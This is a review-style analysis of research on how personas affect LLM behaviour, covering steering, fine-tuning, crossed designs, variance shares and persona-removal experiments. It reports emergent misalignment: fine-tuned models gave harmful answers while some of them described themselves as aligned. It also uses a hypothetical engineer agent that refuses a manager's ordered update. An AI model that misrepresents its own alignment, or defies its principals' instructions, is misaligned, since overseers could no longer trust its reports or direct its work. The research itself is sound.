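In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Jiaqi Chen (not Runjin Chen of *Persona Vectors*), Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model a personality changes its performance. They steered single neurons instead of a whole direction. For each Big Five trait, they found one group of neurons that were active more often in high-trait text and another that were active more often in low-trait text. They boosted one group and suppressed the other while the model answered, which gave ten personas, one high and one low for each trait. Every persona and the unsteered baseline answered the same questions from six benchmarks, with no randomness in the choice of tokens.

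In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personas improved instruction-following on the IFEval benchmark, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points on average. All ten worsened multi-step reasoning on BBH, where low extraversion reduced scores by 39.5 points. Chen and colleagues define direction consistency as the share of models whose change has the same sign as the average change. It was about 0.98 for IFEval and 1.00 for BBH, but about 0.75 for GPQA (expert knowledge) and MuSR (reasoning over stories). With four models, 0.75 is weak evidence of a consistent effect, because pure noise would give about two-thirds on average.

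High and low extraversion both improved instruction-following on IFEval and worsened reasoning on BBH, so the shift they share probably isn't an effect of personality. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a global change in the model's cognitive state. It might equally come from altering many neurons at once, although damage alone would hardly explain why instruction-following improved. The study reports no control that alters the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

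Subtracting the low persona's score from the high persona's removes any effect the two share. High openness beat low openness by an average of 11.2 points and high extraversion beat low extraversion by 10.4, with the same sign in about 90% of model-task combinations. For neuroticism the difference was −1.9 points, and the sign agreed in only 57%. These differences are better evidence that a particular trait matters, if boosting and suppressing disturb the model equally. They may not hold for larger models, because within the Qwen2.5 family the effects on reasoning and mathematics peaked at 7 billion parameters and were close to noise at 14 billion.

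### A risk-taking direction

A vector can be added at the same strength in a questionnaire and in a task, whereas a prompt may interact differently with the wording of each. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare what four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reported about risk with what they chose. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, earning points for each but losing heavily if it hit a loss card. In the other, it decided how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. One questionnaire covered general personality, and the other covered risky activities.

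Kocielnik and colleagues scaled each vector by σ, the normal variation of the model's activations along it, so that h' = h + ασv. They measured the effect as the difference between the results of adding the scaled vector and subtracting it. They counted an effect only if it exceeded the average effect of random vectors by more than 3.5 standard deviations.

Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking or extraverted person passed this test in 31 of 40 questionnaire comparisons and in none of the 40 task comparisons. Vectors built from the model's own bold and timid choices passed in all 16 task comparisons but had little effect on questionnaire answers, and only 7% of their effect carried over from one task to the other. A later section discusses the same gap between questionnaires and tasks for prompted personas.

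Vectors built from task instructions seemed to shift both task behavior and questionnaire answers, passing in 11 of 16 task comparisons and 24 of 32 questionnaire comparisons. But one instruction read "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", which asks for a large number as well as for risk. When the researchers subtracted twelve directions representing surface cues, such as quantities and answer formats, only 32% of the effect on the tasks remained (interval 18% to 47%). Quantity cues accounted for most of the loss, so wording was still a confound, introduced through the text used to build the vectors.

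Each of these effects is pooled over 20 conditions. Twelve combine four openings of the system prompt (none, a makeup artist, a political columnist and a web developer) with three ranges of layers, and the other eight combine the same openings with two alternative ways of building the vector. The researchers describe these variations as "robustness perturbations, not ablations". An ablation removes a component to see whether the effect disappears, while a perturbation swaps one reasonable choice for another. An effect that holds across all 20 conditions doesn't depend on any single choice among them, but its cause may be something they all share, such as a cue to pick large numbers, which the researchers found only through the subtraction.

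Differences between the conditions are just as hard to interpret. Steering only the middle layers reduced the effect to 0.61 of its full size, but it also added the vector at fewer layers, so the drop doesn't show that the omitted layers were especially important.

### Personas installed by training

Developers can also train a persona into a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful material often produces harmful behaviour on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned six copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different kind of harmful material, and asked each copy 350 questions about discrimination, danger and social issues, ten times per question.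 Five of the six models gave at least one harmful answer to 87% to 97% of the questions, and the model trained on insecure code did so for 65%.

The models' self-descriptions differed far more. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice picked the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned one every time. The insecure-code model also chose its own answer over a substitute in 97% of cases when its answer was harmless, but in only 14% when it was very harmful. Calling all six "the misaligned persona" would hide this difference. A researcher who relied on self-description would have judged three harmful models safe.

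Editing the prompt can't remove a fine-tuned persona. An experimenter can restore the original model by deleting the sentence that sets a prompted persona, or by setting α to zero when steering. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers from which the model computes every answer, so the altered model answers even when the prompt is empty. Adding "You are a careful adviser" places a second persona on top of the trained one, and any improvement reflects the two combined.

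The baseline therefore has to be another model. Weckauff and colleagues used the original Qwen, so their comparison measures the total effect of the fine-tuning, including the effects of the subject matter, the style of the examples and the extra training. A model fine-tuned on the same amount of good medical advice, in the same format, would be a closer comparison for the one trained on bad advice.

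Steering during training doesn't guarantee a clean separation either. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that encourage hallucination while adding a hallucination vector, then removed the vector for testing. The idea is that the weights don't need to learn a trait that the vector already supplies. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest setting left hallucination at 77% on the trait score but cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 72% to 4%. The fine-tuning data had apparently weakened refusals, and the vector may mostly have counteracted that. Each figure comes from a single run.

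### Steered and prompted personas

Most developers set a persona with a prompt, so a steering result is useful to them only if steering and prompting have similar effects. Two papers give reason to doubt that they do. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode its Big Five vectors. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), prompting did better than vectors or fine-tuning at setting scores on a personality inventory. Steering also requires access to the network's internals, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open models well below the frontier.

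Kocielnik and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary, as the methods ranked in a similar order when they supplied the same texts as prompts instead of vectors. Both versions would be worth running for the cautious engineer persona. If the prompt and the vector both make the model refuse the update, the prompt's length and position are unlikely to be responsible. The word "cautious" might still be responsible, unless the experimenter built the vector from text that doesn't contain it.

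## Crossing personas with tasks

A persona effect measured in one task may disappear or reverse in another. Experimenters check for this with a crossed design, which runs every persona in every task. Chen and colleagues used one in their steering experiment and found that all ten personalities improved performance on one benchmark and worsened it on another.

### Main effects and interaction

Suppose a cautious and a bold persona each investigate two faults, and the experimenter records the share of their actions that are document lookups. The figures are invented.

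| | Task one | Task two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Bold | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 55% | 25% | 40% |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes on average over the levels of the other factor. The main effect of the task is 30 points. The main effect of the persona is zero, because both personas average 40%. But the cautious persona consults documents 10 points more often than the bold one in task one and 10 points less often in task two. The interaction is the difference between these two persona effects:

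(60 − 50) − (20 − 30) = 20 points

The persona affects both tasks, but in opposite directions, so the effects cancel out in the average. The reversal could have an ordinary cause, such as task two being an emergency in which a cautious engineer might well shut the machine down before opening the manual.

Researchers often summarise a crossed experiment by dividing up the variance, a method known as analysis of variance or ANOVA. The share that belongs to one effect is η² (eta squared), the effect's sum of squares divided by the total:

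η² = SS(effect) / SS(total)

In the table, the four cells differ from the overall average of 40 by 20, 10, −20 and −10 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,000. The task averages are 15 points above and below 40, so the task accounts for 4 × 15² = 900 of that total. The persona averages are both 40, so the persona accounts for none of it. Each cell still differs from its task average by 5 points, and the interaction accounts for these remaining differences, 4 × 5² = 100. The task therefore explains 90% of the variance, the interaction 10% and the persona 0%.

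Real sessions also vary at random. If the standard deviation within each cell is 10 points, the task explains 64% of the variance, the interaction 7% and chance 29%. In an experiment with only task one and the same random variation, the persona would explain 20%.

### Three games with one structure

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, crossed personas with stories. They built three text games with the same rules but different stories. In the island game, the agent is a student looking for the cause of a disease outbreak. In the IT game it is a support engineer with an urgent ticket, and in the mansion game it is a detective investigating a diamond theft.

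Every game has four stages, in which the agent categorises the problem, identifies it, traces its source and resolves it. At each turn it chooses from a menu of four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test or moving to another location. It can use each source of information only once per stage. Between stages the game clears the agent's context and carries over only the agent's last answer, which limits how much an early difference between two personas can affect later stages.

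The ten personas are learning styles, such as "methodical and thorough" or "big-picture", and their descriptions stay the same in all three games. Each of three models (LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played seven scenarios per game with every persona and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

The stories produced very different behaviour. These are GPT-4o's averages over all the personas, as shares of its actions, with moves making up the rest:

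| Game | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| IT | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Mansion | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models showed the same pattern, with most reading in the IT game, most talking on the island and most testing in the mansion. For these three kinds of action, story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as persona. Persona explained more variance than story in only one comparison, which was moving in LLaMA (25% against 21%). Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on 16 measures of each session's behaviour. The classifiers identified the right game at least 99.7% of the time, but the right persona only 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

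Wang and colleagues call these tendencies "narrative priors" and attribute them to the models' training text, where medicine is associated with consultation and computing with documentation. To test this, they predicted that a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, would bring more conversation than the average of the first three. Conversation made up 21.3% of GPT-4o's actions in the fourth game, compared with an average of 17.7% in the first three. This result is modest support, because the prediction concerned only the direction of one difference in one model.

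The habits that came with a story were not always useful. In the IT game, reading more correlated with success in every model (about 0.34). On the island, talking more correlated negatively with success in GPT-4o (−0.29) but positively in LLaMA (0.18). Wang and colleagues conclude that these habits often hurt performance. They may be right, but an agent might also talk more because it is stuck.

Personas mattered a good deal within a single story. They explained up to 64% of the variance in the IT game, averaged over measures, and LLaMA's success rate on the island ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. Persona's larger share of the variance within a story doesn't show that persona effects change drastically between stories. Suppose story explains 90% of the variance, persona 3% and chance 7%. Within one story the 90% disappears, and persona's share rises to 30% even though its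 effect is the same in every story. The interaction between persona and story would show whether persona effects differ between stories, but Wang and colleagues don't report its share of the variance.

### What a share of variance depends on

In the invented example, the persona explained none of the variance. If we replace task two with one that resembles task one, and the cautious persona consults documents 55% of the time in the new task and the bold one 45%, the result changes. Leaving chance aside, the persona now explains 80% of the variance and the task 20%, although the personas and their behaviour in task one are the same as before.

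Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, described this problem for genes and environments. He calls the analysis of variance "local" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments are in the sample. One of his diagrams shows two genotypes whose lines cross as the temperature rises, so neither is superior overall. A researcher who sampled mostly cold environments would find a strong genetic effect and almost no interaction. Lewontin also doubts that an effect can be divided into separate shares when its causes interact. If two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine how much of the wall each man built by measuring volumes.

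The figure of 5 to 31 times applies only to these three stories and ten personas. An outbreak, a computer fault and a theft call for quite different kinds of work, whereas the personas are all types of learner. With three kinds of IT fault and personas ranging from a saboteur to a safety inspector, the persona could easily account for more variance than the story. The unequal number of levels does not inflate the ratio, because a factor with ten levels picks up more variance by chance than one with three, which favours the persona.

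The games also differ in size. The IT game has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, while the mansion has 15 documents and the others have 12. These differences are too small to explain why GPT-4o talked nearly five times as often on the island as in the IT game. The meaning of an action is harder to match across games. "Testing" covers trying out items on the island, running diagnostics in the IT game and checking alibis in the mansion, and a sensible investigator might test more in one game than in another.

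The agent's role also changes with the story. It is a student, an engineer or a detective, and such a role counts as a persona elsewhere in this report. Some of the variance that Wang and colleagues assign to the story may therefore come from the role. A fuller crossing would vary the role within each story, for example by putting the detective in the IT department and the engineer in the mansion.

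All three models were well behind the most capable ones available when the study appeared. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, used a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and did report interactions. They crossed six personality prompts (one for each Big Five trait and one with no trait) with three roles (chat partner, shop assistant and customer) and three styles (emotional, rational and unspecified). The model held 20 conversations in English for each combination, and a second model rated how strongly each trait came across. Their measure, ω², is a version of η² corrected for chance.

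When they crossed personality with role alone, the personality prompt explained 93% of the variance in neuroticism but only 5% in agreeableness. For conscientiousness, the interaction explained the most variance (20%), ahead of role (17%) and personality (13%), so the same instruction to be conscientious came across differently in a shop and in a chat. Extraversion showed no interaction.

The same study shows how much the shares of variance depend on the design. The openness prompt explained 25% of the variance in openness when crossed with role, 73% with style, and 31% with both. These figures come from one prompt, one model and one rater. They also measure the impression a conversation makes, which a persona can change more easily than a choice of action.

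In *Stable Personas* (2026), persona explained still more of the variance, 92% in models' self-reports and 90% in observers' ratings. The other factors in that analysis were the choice of model and the prompt, so none of the variance came from changing the task. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for psychologists, warns against comparing η² between studies because the total variance grows with each variable an experimenter manipulates.

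### The share that persona explains in people

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined how much of the disagreement between human annotators comes from who the annotators are. They used ten datasets of texts that people had rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and fitted a regression that predicted each rating from the annotator's characteristics, with a separate average for each text. They report that characteristics such as age, gender and political attitude explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance, although their table includes one dataset at 0.5%. The texts themselves explained up to 70%. For comparison, similar variables explained 72% of the variance in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

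The resemblance to Wang and colleagues is superficial. The material outweighs the persona in both studies, but the 1.4% to 10.6% describes differences between human annotators, who were not assigned personas and whose characteristics depended on who signed up. Wang and colleagues wrote ten distinct personas, gave them to a model and counted its actions. The numerators therefore measure different things. The denominators also contain different sources of variation, since the annotation study used thousands of social-media posts and Wang and colleagues used three games.

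Personal characteristics that explain little of the variance in people's responses may still have a large effect on a model's. In the sample of one toxicity dataset that Hu and Collier gave to models, annotators' characteristics explained about 3% of the variance in the human ratings. Adding those characteristics to the prompt raised the R² between Llama-2-70b's predictions and the human ratings from 0.17 to 0.40. Hu and Collier describe the Llama-2 models as arguably too sensitive to persona information. Their regression is still useful for its original purpose, judging how much personas could improve a simulation of people.

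### Which effects carry over

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a persona has recognisable effects across stories. They trained a classifier to identify personas in one game and applied it to another. Its average accuracy was 10.4%, against 10% by chance, and they conclude that persona effects are specific to each story.

That conclusion is too strong, because a classifier can fail in this way even when the persona effect is identical in both tasks. Suppose the cautious persona consults documents 60% of the time in task one and the bold persona 50%, and the rates in task two are 30% and 20%. A classifier trained on task one learns to label any session above 55% cautious. It then labels every session in task two bold and is right half the time, which is chance, even though the cautious persona consults documents ten percentage points more often in both tasks.

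The classifier trained on the IT game, where agents rarely talk, labelled 97% of the island sessions "social collaborative", the persona that prefers conversation. It seems to have mistaken a difference between the games for a difference between personas. In four of the six pairings, the classifier gave that label to more than 70% of sessions. A classifier that gives every session the same label is right 10% of the time, however the personas behave.

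The study's second measure deals with this problem. The Behavioral Consistency Index (BCI) asks whether a persona departs from the average persona in the same way in every story. Let b be a persona's average on one of the 16 measures in one story, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation over the ten personas in that story. The standardised score is

z = (b − μ) / σ

Each persona then has a profile of 16 z-scores per story. The index is the average correlation between its profiles in the three pairs of stories:

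BCI = (r(island, IT) + r(island, mansion) + r(IT, mansion)) / 3

A value near 1 means that the persona stands out in the same ways in every story, while a value near zero means that its profile in one story doesn't help predict its profile in another. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 95% of the values fell below 0.33.

In LLaMA, at least five personas exceeded that threshold, led by social collaborative at 0.80 and confident decisive at 0.73, so several persona effects carried over even though the classifier scored only 11%. No persona reached the threshold in GPT-4o, where the highest score was 0.28, and only one did in GPT-OSS-120B. The confident decisive persona scored −0.15 in GPT-OSS-120B, so consistency evidently depends on the model as well as on the description.

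Wang and colleagues suggest using the index to select personas that will transfer, but most of the improvement they report may come from having fewer personas to tell apart. Keeping only the five most consistent personas, as judged from two stories, raised the classifier's accuracy in the third story from about 11% to 23%. A classifier that always answers "social collaborative" would score 20% with five personas, 33% with three and 14% with seven, provided that persona is among them. The reported gains for three and seven personas bring accuracy to roughly 36% and 14%.

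### Behavioural anchors

Wang and colleagues introduce behavioural anchors to explain why some personas are more consistent than others. A measure is an anchor for a persona if its z-score is above 0.3 in every story or below −0.3 in every story. In LLaMA, the social collaborative persona had six anchors and the big-picture persona had none. They attribute this difference to the menu, which has an item corresponding to "prefers learning through conversation" but none corresponding to high-level thinking.

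Across the 30 combinations of model and persona, the number of anchors explained 65% of the variance in BCI. This is weaker support than it looks because both numbers are calculated from the same z-scores. A persona that deviates in the same direction on many measures will tend to have correlated profiles almost by definition. The measures also overlap: talking more raises its share of all actions and of information-gathering actions, and usually the number of characters consulted, so six anchors may reflect only one or two habits.

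Wang and colleagues got better evidence by rewriting the social collaborative persona for GPT-4o without its concrete action words. For example, "conversation and discussion" became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". They ran 63 sessions with each version. BCI fell from 0.22 to 0.01, with an interval for the difference of −0.38 to −0.04. The persona's z-score for talking fell in all three stories, for instance from 0.88 to 0.34 in the IT game.

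The percentage overstates the strength of the result. The original score of 0.22 was already below the threshold for shuffled labels, and most of the fall came from one pair of stories, the IT and mansion games. The rewrite also turned plain English into academic jargon, which may have been harder for the model to act on. A description such as "values other people's views and likes working with them" would remove the action words and keep the plain English.

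A second rewrite removed the action words from the coverage-focused persona, whose goal is to "examine each available resource once". BCI fell from 0.862 to 0.370, mostly in comparisons with the island game. Taken alone, this is a larger and clearer effect. But elsewhere in the study, the original version of this persona has a BCI of about zero in GPT-4o and ranks near the bottom for consistency. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the second rewrite can't yet count as a clean replication.

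Action words do not fully explain how consistent a persona is. The quick, intuitive persona contains none of the words on the researchers' list but ranks second for consistency, apparently because skimming and moving on is distinctive behaviour in any of the games. The coverage-focused persona contains four, but together they suggest every kind of action.

Results from a board game fit the idea that concrete wording helps. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave models personas for playing Ludo and found that most had weak effects. The greedy persona had the strongest effects. The study attributes this to the persona naming a goal (advancing towards home), while others named only a manner of playing. One model, Haiku, captured opponents' pieces 88% of the time when told to play safely, compared with 66% under the neutral prompt.

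### Direct orders and coded actions

If a persona's effect carries over between stories better when its wording points to an action, a direct order should carry over better still. Wang and colleagues replaced the personas with directives that told GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on reading, talking or testing. The target action increased in eight of nine combinations of directive and game. Its share still varied between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points, depending on the directive, compared with 13 to 33 points without one. Wang and colleagues say that this spread matches or exceeds the spread without directives, but for reading it must have narrowed, from about 33 points to at most 27.

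The directive to run tests had no effect in the mansion. Wang and colleagues say the story had already pushed testing as high as it would go, but tests made up only about 19% of actions there, far short of the 60% the directive required. The agent may have run out of tests, since it could run each only once per stage.

They also checked whether the story effects came from the verbs on the menu. In 21 sessions with GPT-4o, codes such as ACTION_ALPHA replaced "read", "talk" and the other verbs. On the island, talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions and reading fell from 29% to 4%. In the IT game, the agent still spent 59% of its actions on reading. In the mansion, testing rose from 18% to 32%, but with seven sessions per game, that increase could be due to chance. The stories evidently affect behavior even without the verbs, though the model may still have inferred what each code did from the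 names of people and objects.

The researchers report coded-menu results only for the effect of the stories, but the coded menu would also have been a good test of anchors. If "prefers conversation" works equally well when the action is listed as a code, the model must be connecting the preference with what the action does. The model is matching words if the anchor raises talking only when the menu contains the word "talk".

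### A character or an instruction in disguise

A persona that makes the same action more likely in every story produces a high BCI, whether the model has taken on a character with a stable preference or has followed an instruction it found in the description.

The prompts strongly support the instruction reading. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept direct orders out of their personas, on the grounds that these would make transfer trivial. But each persona came with a reminder at every stage, and the one for social collaborative, "Start with conversations to get oriented", was an order to perform the action being counted. The rewrite changed this reminder along with the description, so it removed an instruction as well as a trait. On this reading, the experiment shows that a model talks less when it is no longer told to start by talking, and the character isn't needed to explain the result.

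On the other reading, preferring conversation is part of being sociable, and a description stripped of all behaviour hardly describes anyone. A character also doesn't have to behave the same way everywhere. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, cite three decades of personality research in which a person's behaviour varies more between situations than people differ from one another. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) applies the same idea to language models given a personality prompt. A sociable engineer who reads the server logs before ringing a colleague is still sociable, so a low BCI doesn't prove that the character has gone. However, Harry and Feng add that a fixed persona doesn't specify how this particular person changes from one situation to another, so the model improvises the change, perhaps in a way that would suit anybody with the same description.

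In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that persona effects go beyond instruction-following. They gave models, mainly one with 4 billion parameters, the personas of police officers and had them choose between responses to situations from police work. The trait scores derived from these choices also predicted results on benchmarks for truthfulness and emotional understanding, which are unrelated to policing. An instruction about a particular police action would not obviously produce that relationship.

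The instruction reading is simpler for the personas in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, at least for talking, which the prompt names explicitly. Separating the two readings requires measuring behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. If an engineer described as someone who "always runs a test first" runs more tests, the model may only be following an instruction. But if the same engineer also makes a backup, asks who will be affected and delays the update until quiet hours, in several tasks, an instruction to run tests no longer explains the model's behaviour.

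## Removing the persona, or part of it

Crossed designs need several tasks with the same structure, such as three text games that share one menu, and such tasks leave out most of what happens over a long story or a working day. Removing the persona can measure its effect in a richer setting. The experimenter lets the model act in character, pauses the run at one decision, deletes the persona from the prompt and has the model decide again.

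For example, the cautious engineer might spend forty messages on the payment server, reading logs and asking a colleague for a test, before a manager orders it to install the update. The experimenter copies everything the model received up to that point and deletes only "You are a cautious engineer," leaving the logs, messages and test result in place. If the model refuses with and without the sentence, the sentence wasn't necessary for the refusal. Both runs start from the same history, so differences between conversations can't explain the result.

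The method only works for personas in the prompt, because removing a trained persona means editing the model's weights. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) address that separate problem in *LLM Persona Unlearning*.

### Replaying frozen stories

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, applied removal to fictional characters. They took 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, stopped each one roughly 50% to 70% of the way through, and rebuilt the situation as a simulated world. They chose new or unpublished texts so that the models wouldn't know the endings, and tested each model for memory of them.

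Six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus) each replayed all 40 stories, playing every main character. Another model chose who acted next, decided the consequences of each action and played the minor characters. No model directed the plot. Each main character had a set of goals and a persona card, often several pages long, that described its values, traits, way of speaking, relationships, secrets and typical reactions.

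After each replay, a judge model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) listed the decisions that had consequences, such as granting a request or abandoning a plan. For each one, the researchers rebuilt the prompt without the character's relationships and goals, and replaced its profile with the sentence "You are a character in this story." They kept its name, location and factual memories, along with the history. The model then acted again. This gave 3,846 decision points, each with one action in character and one without the persona.

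The judge placed every action on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes:

| Step | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Yield | Gives way, or drops a claim or plan |
| Hold | Waits, watches or avoids acting |
| Press | Pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating |
| Oppose | Openly refuses, accuses or challenges someone |
| Cross | Uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

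It labelled the two actions without knowing which was which. Separately, it read the persona card and the situation without seeing the action, and named the step the persona called for. It could add one neighbouring step if the card clearly supported it.

In one story, the owner of a manor house orders two visiting restorers, Caspar and Nell, into separate rooms. When GPT played Caspar with his card, it refused to leave Nell. This counts as "oppose", which is also what the judge thought the card called for. Without the card, GPT had Caspar walk towards the room as ordered while looking for exits, which counts as "press". The method is designed to detect this change in action.

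Removing the persona is uninformative if it has already faded by the time of the decision. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found such fading over long dialogues, with models using less wording typical of the persona and more wording typical of the model without one. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the card in every prompt. They also interviewed each character at five points in the replay, using copies of the conversation so that the interviews couldn't affect the story.

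The judge scored the answers against the card on a scale of 100. A character passed if its scores for traits and for relationships each reached 80 in at least four of the five interviews, and if it didn't know another character's secrets in the first interview. The pass rate ranged from 66% of characters (Qwen) to 83% (GPT), which left 2,824 decision points for the main analysis.

### Adherence and efficacy

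Zhang and colleagues report two main quantities. Let y be the step of the action in character, y⁰ the step of the action without the persona, and I the set of steps that the persona supports:

adherence = P(y is in I)

efficacy = P(y is in I and y⁰ ≠ y)

Adherence is the share of decisions that fit the persona. Efficacy is the share that fit the persona and also differ from what the model did without it. For GPT, adherence was 0.86 and efficacy 0.17, which gives the following breakdown of 100 decisions:

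| | Same step without the persona | Different step without the persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the persona | 69 | 17 | 86 |
| Doesn't fit the persona | 6 | 8 | 14 |

In 69 of the 86 decisions that fit the persona, GPT pushed just as hard without it. Scoring only how well GPT stayed in character would have attributed all 86 decisions to the persona. Across the six models, adherence ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Efficacy was 0.07 for Gemini, 0.18 for DeepSeek, and 0.16 or 0.17 for the other four.

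The scale is coarse, so efficacy can miss real changes. Just over half of the decisions called for "press", a step that includes asking a question, proposing a deal and revealing a secret. If a persona led to revealing a secret instead of asking a question, the step would still be "press".

Without the persona, the models were usually more cautious. They chose actions weaker than the persona's range in about one decision in six and stronger than that range in about one in ten. Restoring the persona raised the average action by 0.12 to 0.23 steps in five models, but by only 0.03 in Gemini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go.

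The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the evidence for a cautious default. When the persona called for crossing a line, the models did so 80% of the time, but they also did so 66% of the time without the persona. The other 20% of actions in character could only be weaker, because "cross" is the highest of the five steps. Across all five steps, the published breakdown implies that models in character acted more strongly than the persona called for in about 10% of decisions and less strongly in about 7%.

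The prompt may also have made the default more cautious. In both conditions, it included instructions that "caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation are all acceptable" if they suited the character, and that the model should never add drama for its own sake.

The same problem affects the study's finding about endings. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. The acting models may well avoid decisive acts, but the world model and the rule that ended a replay after two rounds without material change could also have contributed. The researchers didn't test other versions of either.

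Zhang and colleagues also compared each character's interview score for traits with its efficacy, and found rank correlations between −0.22 and +0.09, depending on the model. One character, Isolde, put her own supremacy above any moral rule in every interview and scored 100, but backed down when her card called for force. The models, including GPT and Claude, could evidently describe a character without acting on the description.

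We would expect a correlation near zero even if trait scores and efficacy were related. The average trait score was above 92 for every model, so the scores varied little, and some characters' efficacy was calculated from only three decisions. Efficacy also doesn't measure acting quality, since a model can play a character well without changing what it does.

### What the history carries

The history that Zhang and colleagues kept was itself a product of the persona. If caution led the engineer to ask for a test, deleting the persona forty messages later doesn't delete the test result. Let H₁ be a history produced with the persona and H₀ one produced without it. The total persona effect then has two parts:

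E[Y | persona, H₁] − E[Y | none, H₀] = (E[Y | persona, H₁] − E[Y | none, H₁]) + (E[Y | none, H₁] − E[Y | none, H₀])

Removing the persona at one decision measures the first bracket, which is the persona's direct effect on that decision. The second bracket is its earlier effect, carried through the history. Suppose the engineer refuses the update in 80% of runs when the persona is in every prompt, in 76% when it is missing from only the last prompt, and in 70% when it is in none of them. The total effect is ten percentage points, and removing the persona from the last prompt measures only four of them.

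In ANIMASK the second part may be large. A character who has been lying for ten rounds will probably go on lying, which could help explain why the models crossed a line so often without the persona. The name and memories may also convey some of the persona. For example, Sela is a shopkeeper's daughter whose town has run short of water, and one of the memories on her card is that she wants to understand the source of a magical water supply "more than anything", which is a motive as much as a fact. Zhang and colleagues tried only one way of separating facts from persona.

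They did have GPT replay all 40 stories without personas from the start. Its characters still averaged 79 for traits when graded against the missing cards, compared with 96 when GPT had the cards. GPT could infer part of each character from the world and the scenes already played. But the grader only deducted points for contradicting the card, so a bland answer could also score well. These replays moved further from the original stories than the replays with personas, by about half a point on seven-point scales of plot intensity and of progress towards resolving the central tension. But they can't provide the second bracket, because their characters faced different decisions.

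Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, tested carry-over more directly, after a software fault. Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, received its persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of each session. Later turns kept the conversation but not the persona prompt. After a series of automated status checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else.

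Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in controlled sessions. When a conversation with a person, with many references to the persona, came before the first turn without it, the agent did not visibly lose its identity in any of 20 sessions. When a single automated check came before that turn instead, all 10 sessions went wrong in some way, and in 8 the agent visibly treated Paul as a separate entity. Putting the persona back into the system prompt fixed the problem in 10 out of 10 sessions. None of the 20 control sessions that kept the persona on every turn failed.

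Carry-over therefore seems to depend on what happened just before the decision. This complicates removal experiments, because a dramatic scene and a routine exchange may preserve different amounts of the same persona. The study covers one model and measures which identity the agent adopts, not how it makes difficult decisions. The agent's identity can also change without visible signs. In another set of sessions without the persona, where the user didn't address the agent by name, it behaved normally in all 10 but called itself Claude when asked who it was.

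An experimenter can measure both brackets by crossing the two factors. One set of histories comes from runs with the persona and another from runs without it, and both end at the same decision. The model then makes that decision with and without the persona after each history. Writing two histories that lead naturally to the same decision is hard in a story but quite feasible for a server update.

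### Differences due to chance

Two runs can also differ by chance. ANIMASK compared one action in character with one action without the persona, both sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If the persona had no effect, and the model took the fitting step 90% of the time and another step 10% of the time in both conditions, the two actions would differ in 18% of decisions. The action in character would be the fitting one in half of those, so efficacy would be 0.09 instead of zero.

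In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that the true share of decisions changed by the persona lies between efficacy and adherence, which for GPT means between 17% and 86%. The lower limit depends on the assumption that if the persona made no difference, the run without it would land on the same step as the original. They acknowledge that sampling could break this assumption, but say that sorting actions into five broad steps absorbs the noise. They didn't rerun the unchanged prompt to measure that noise.

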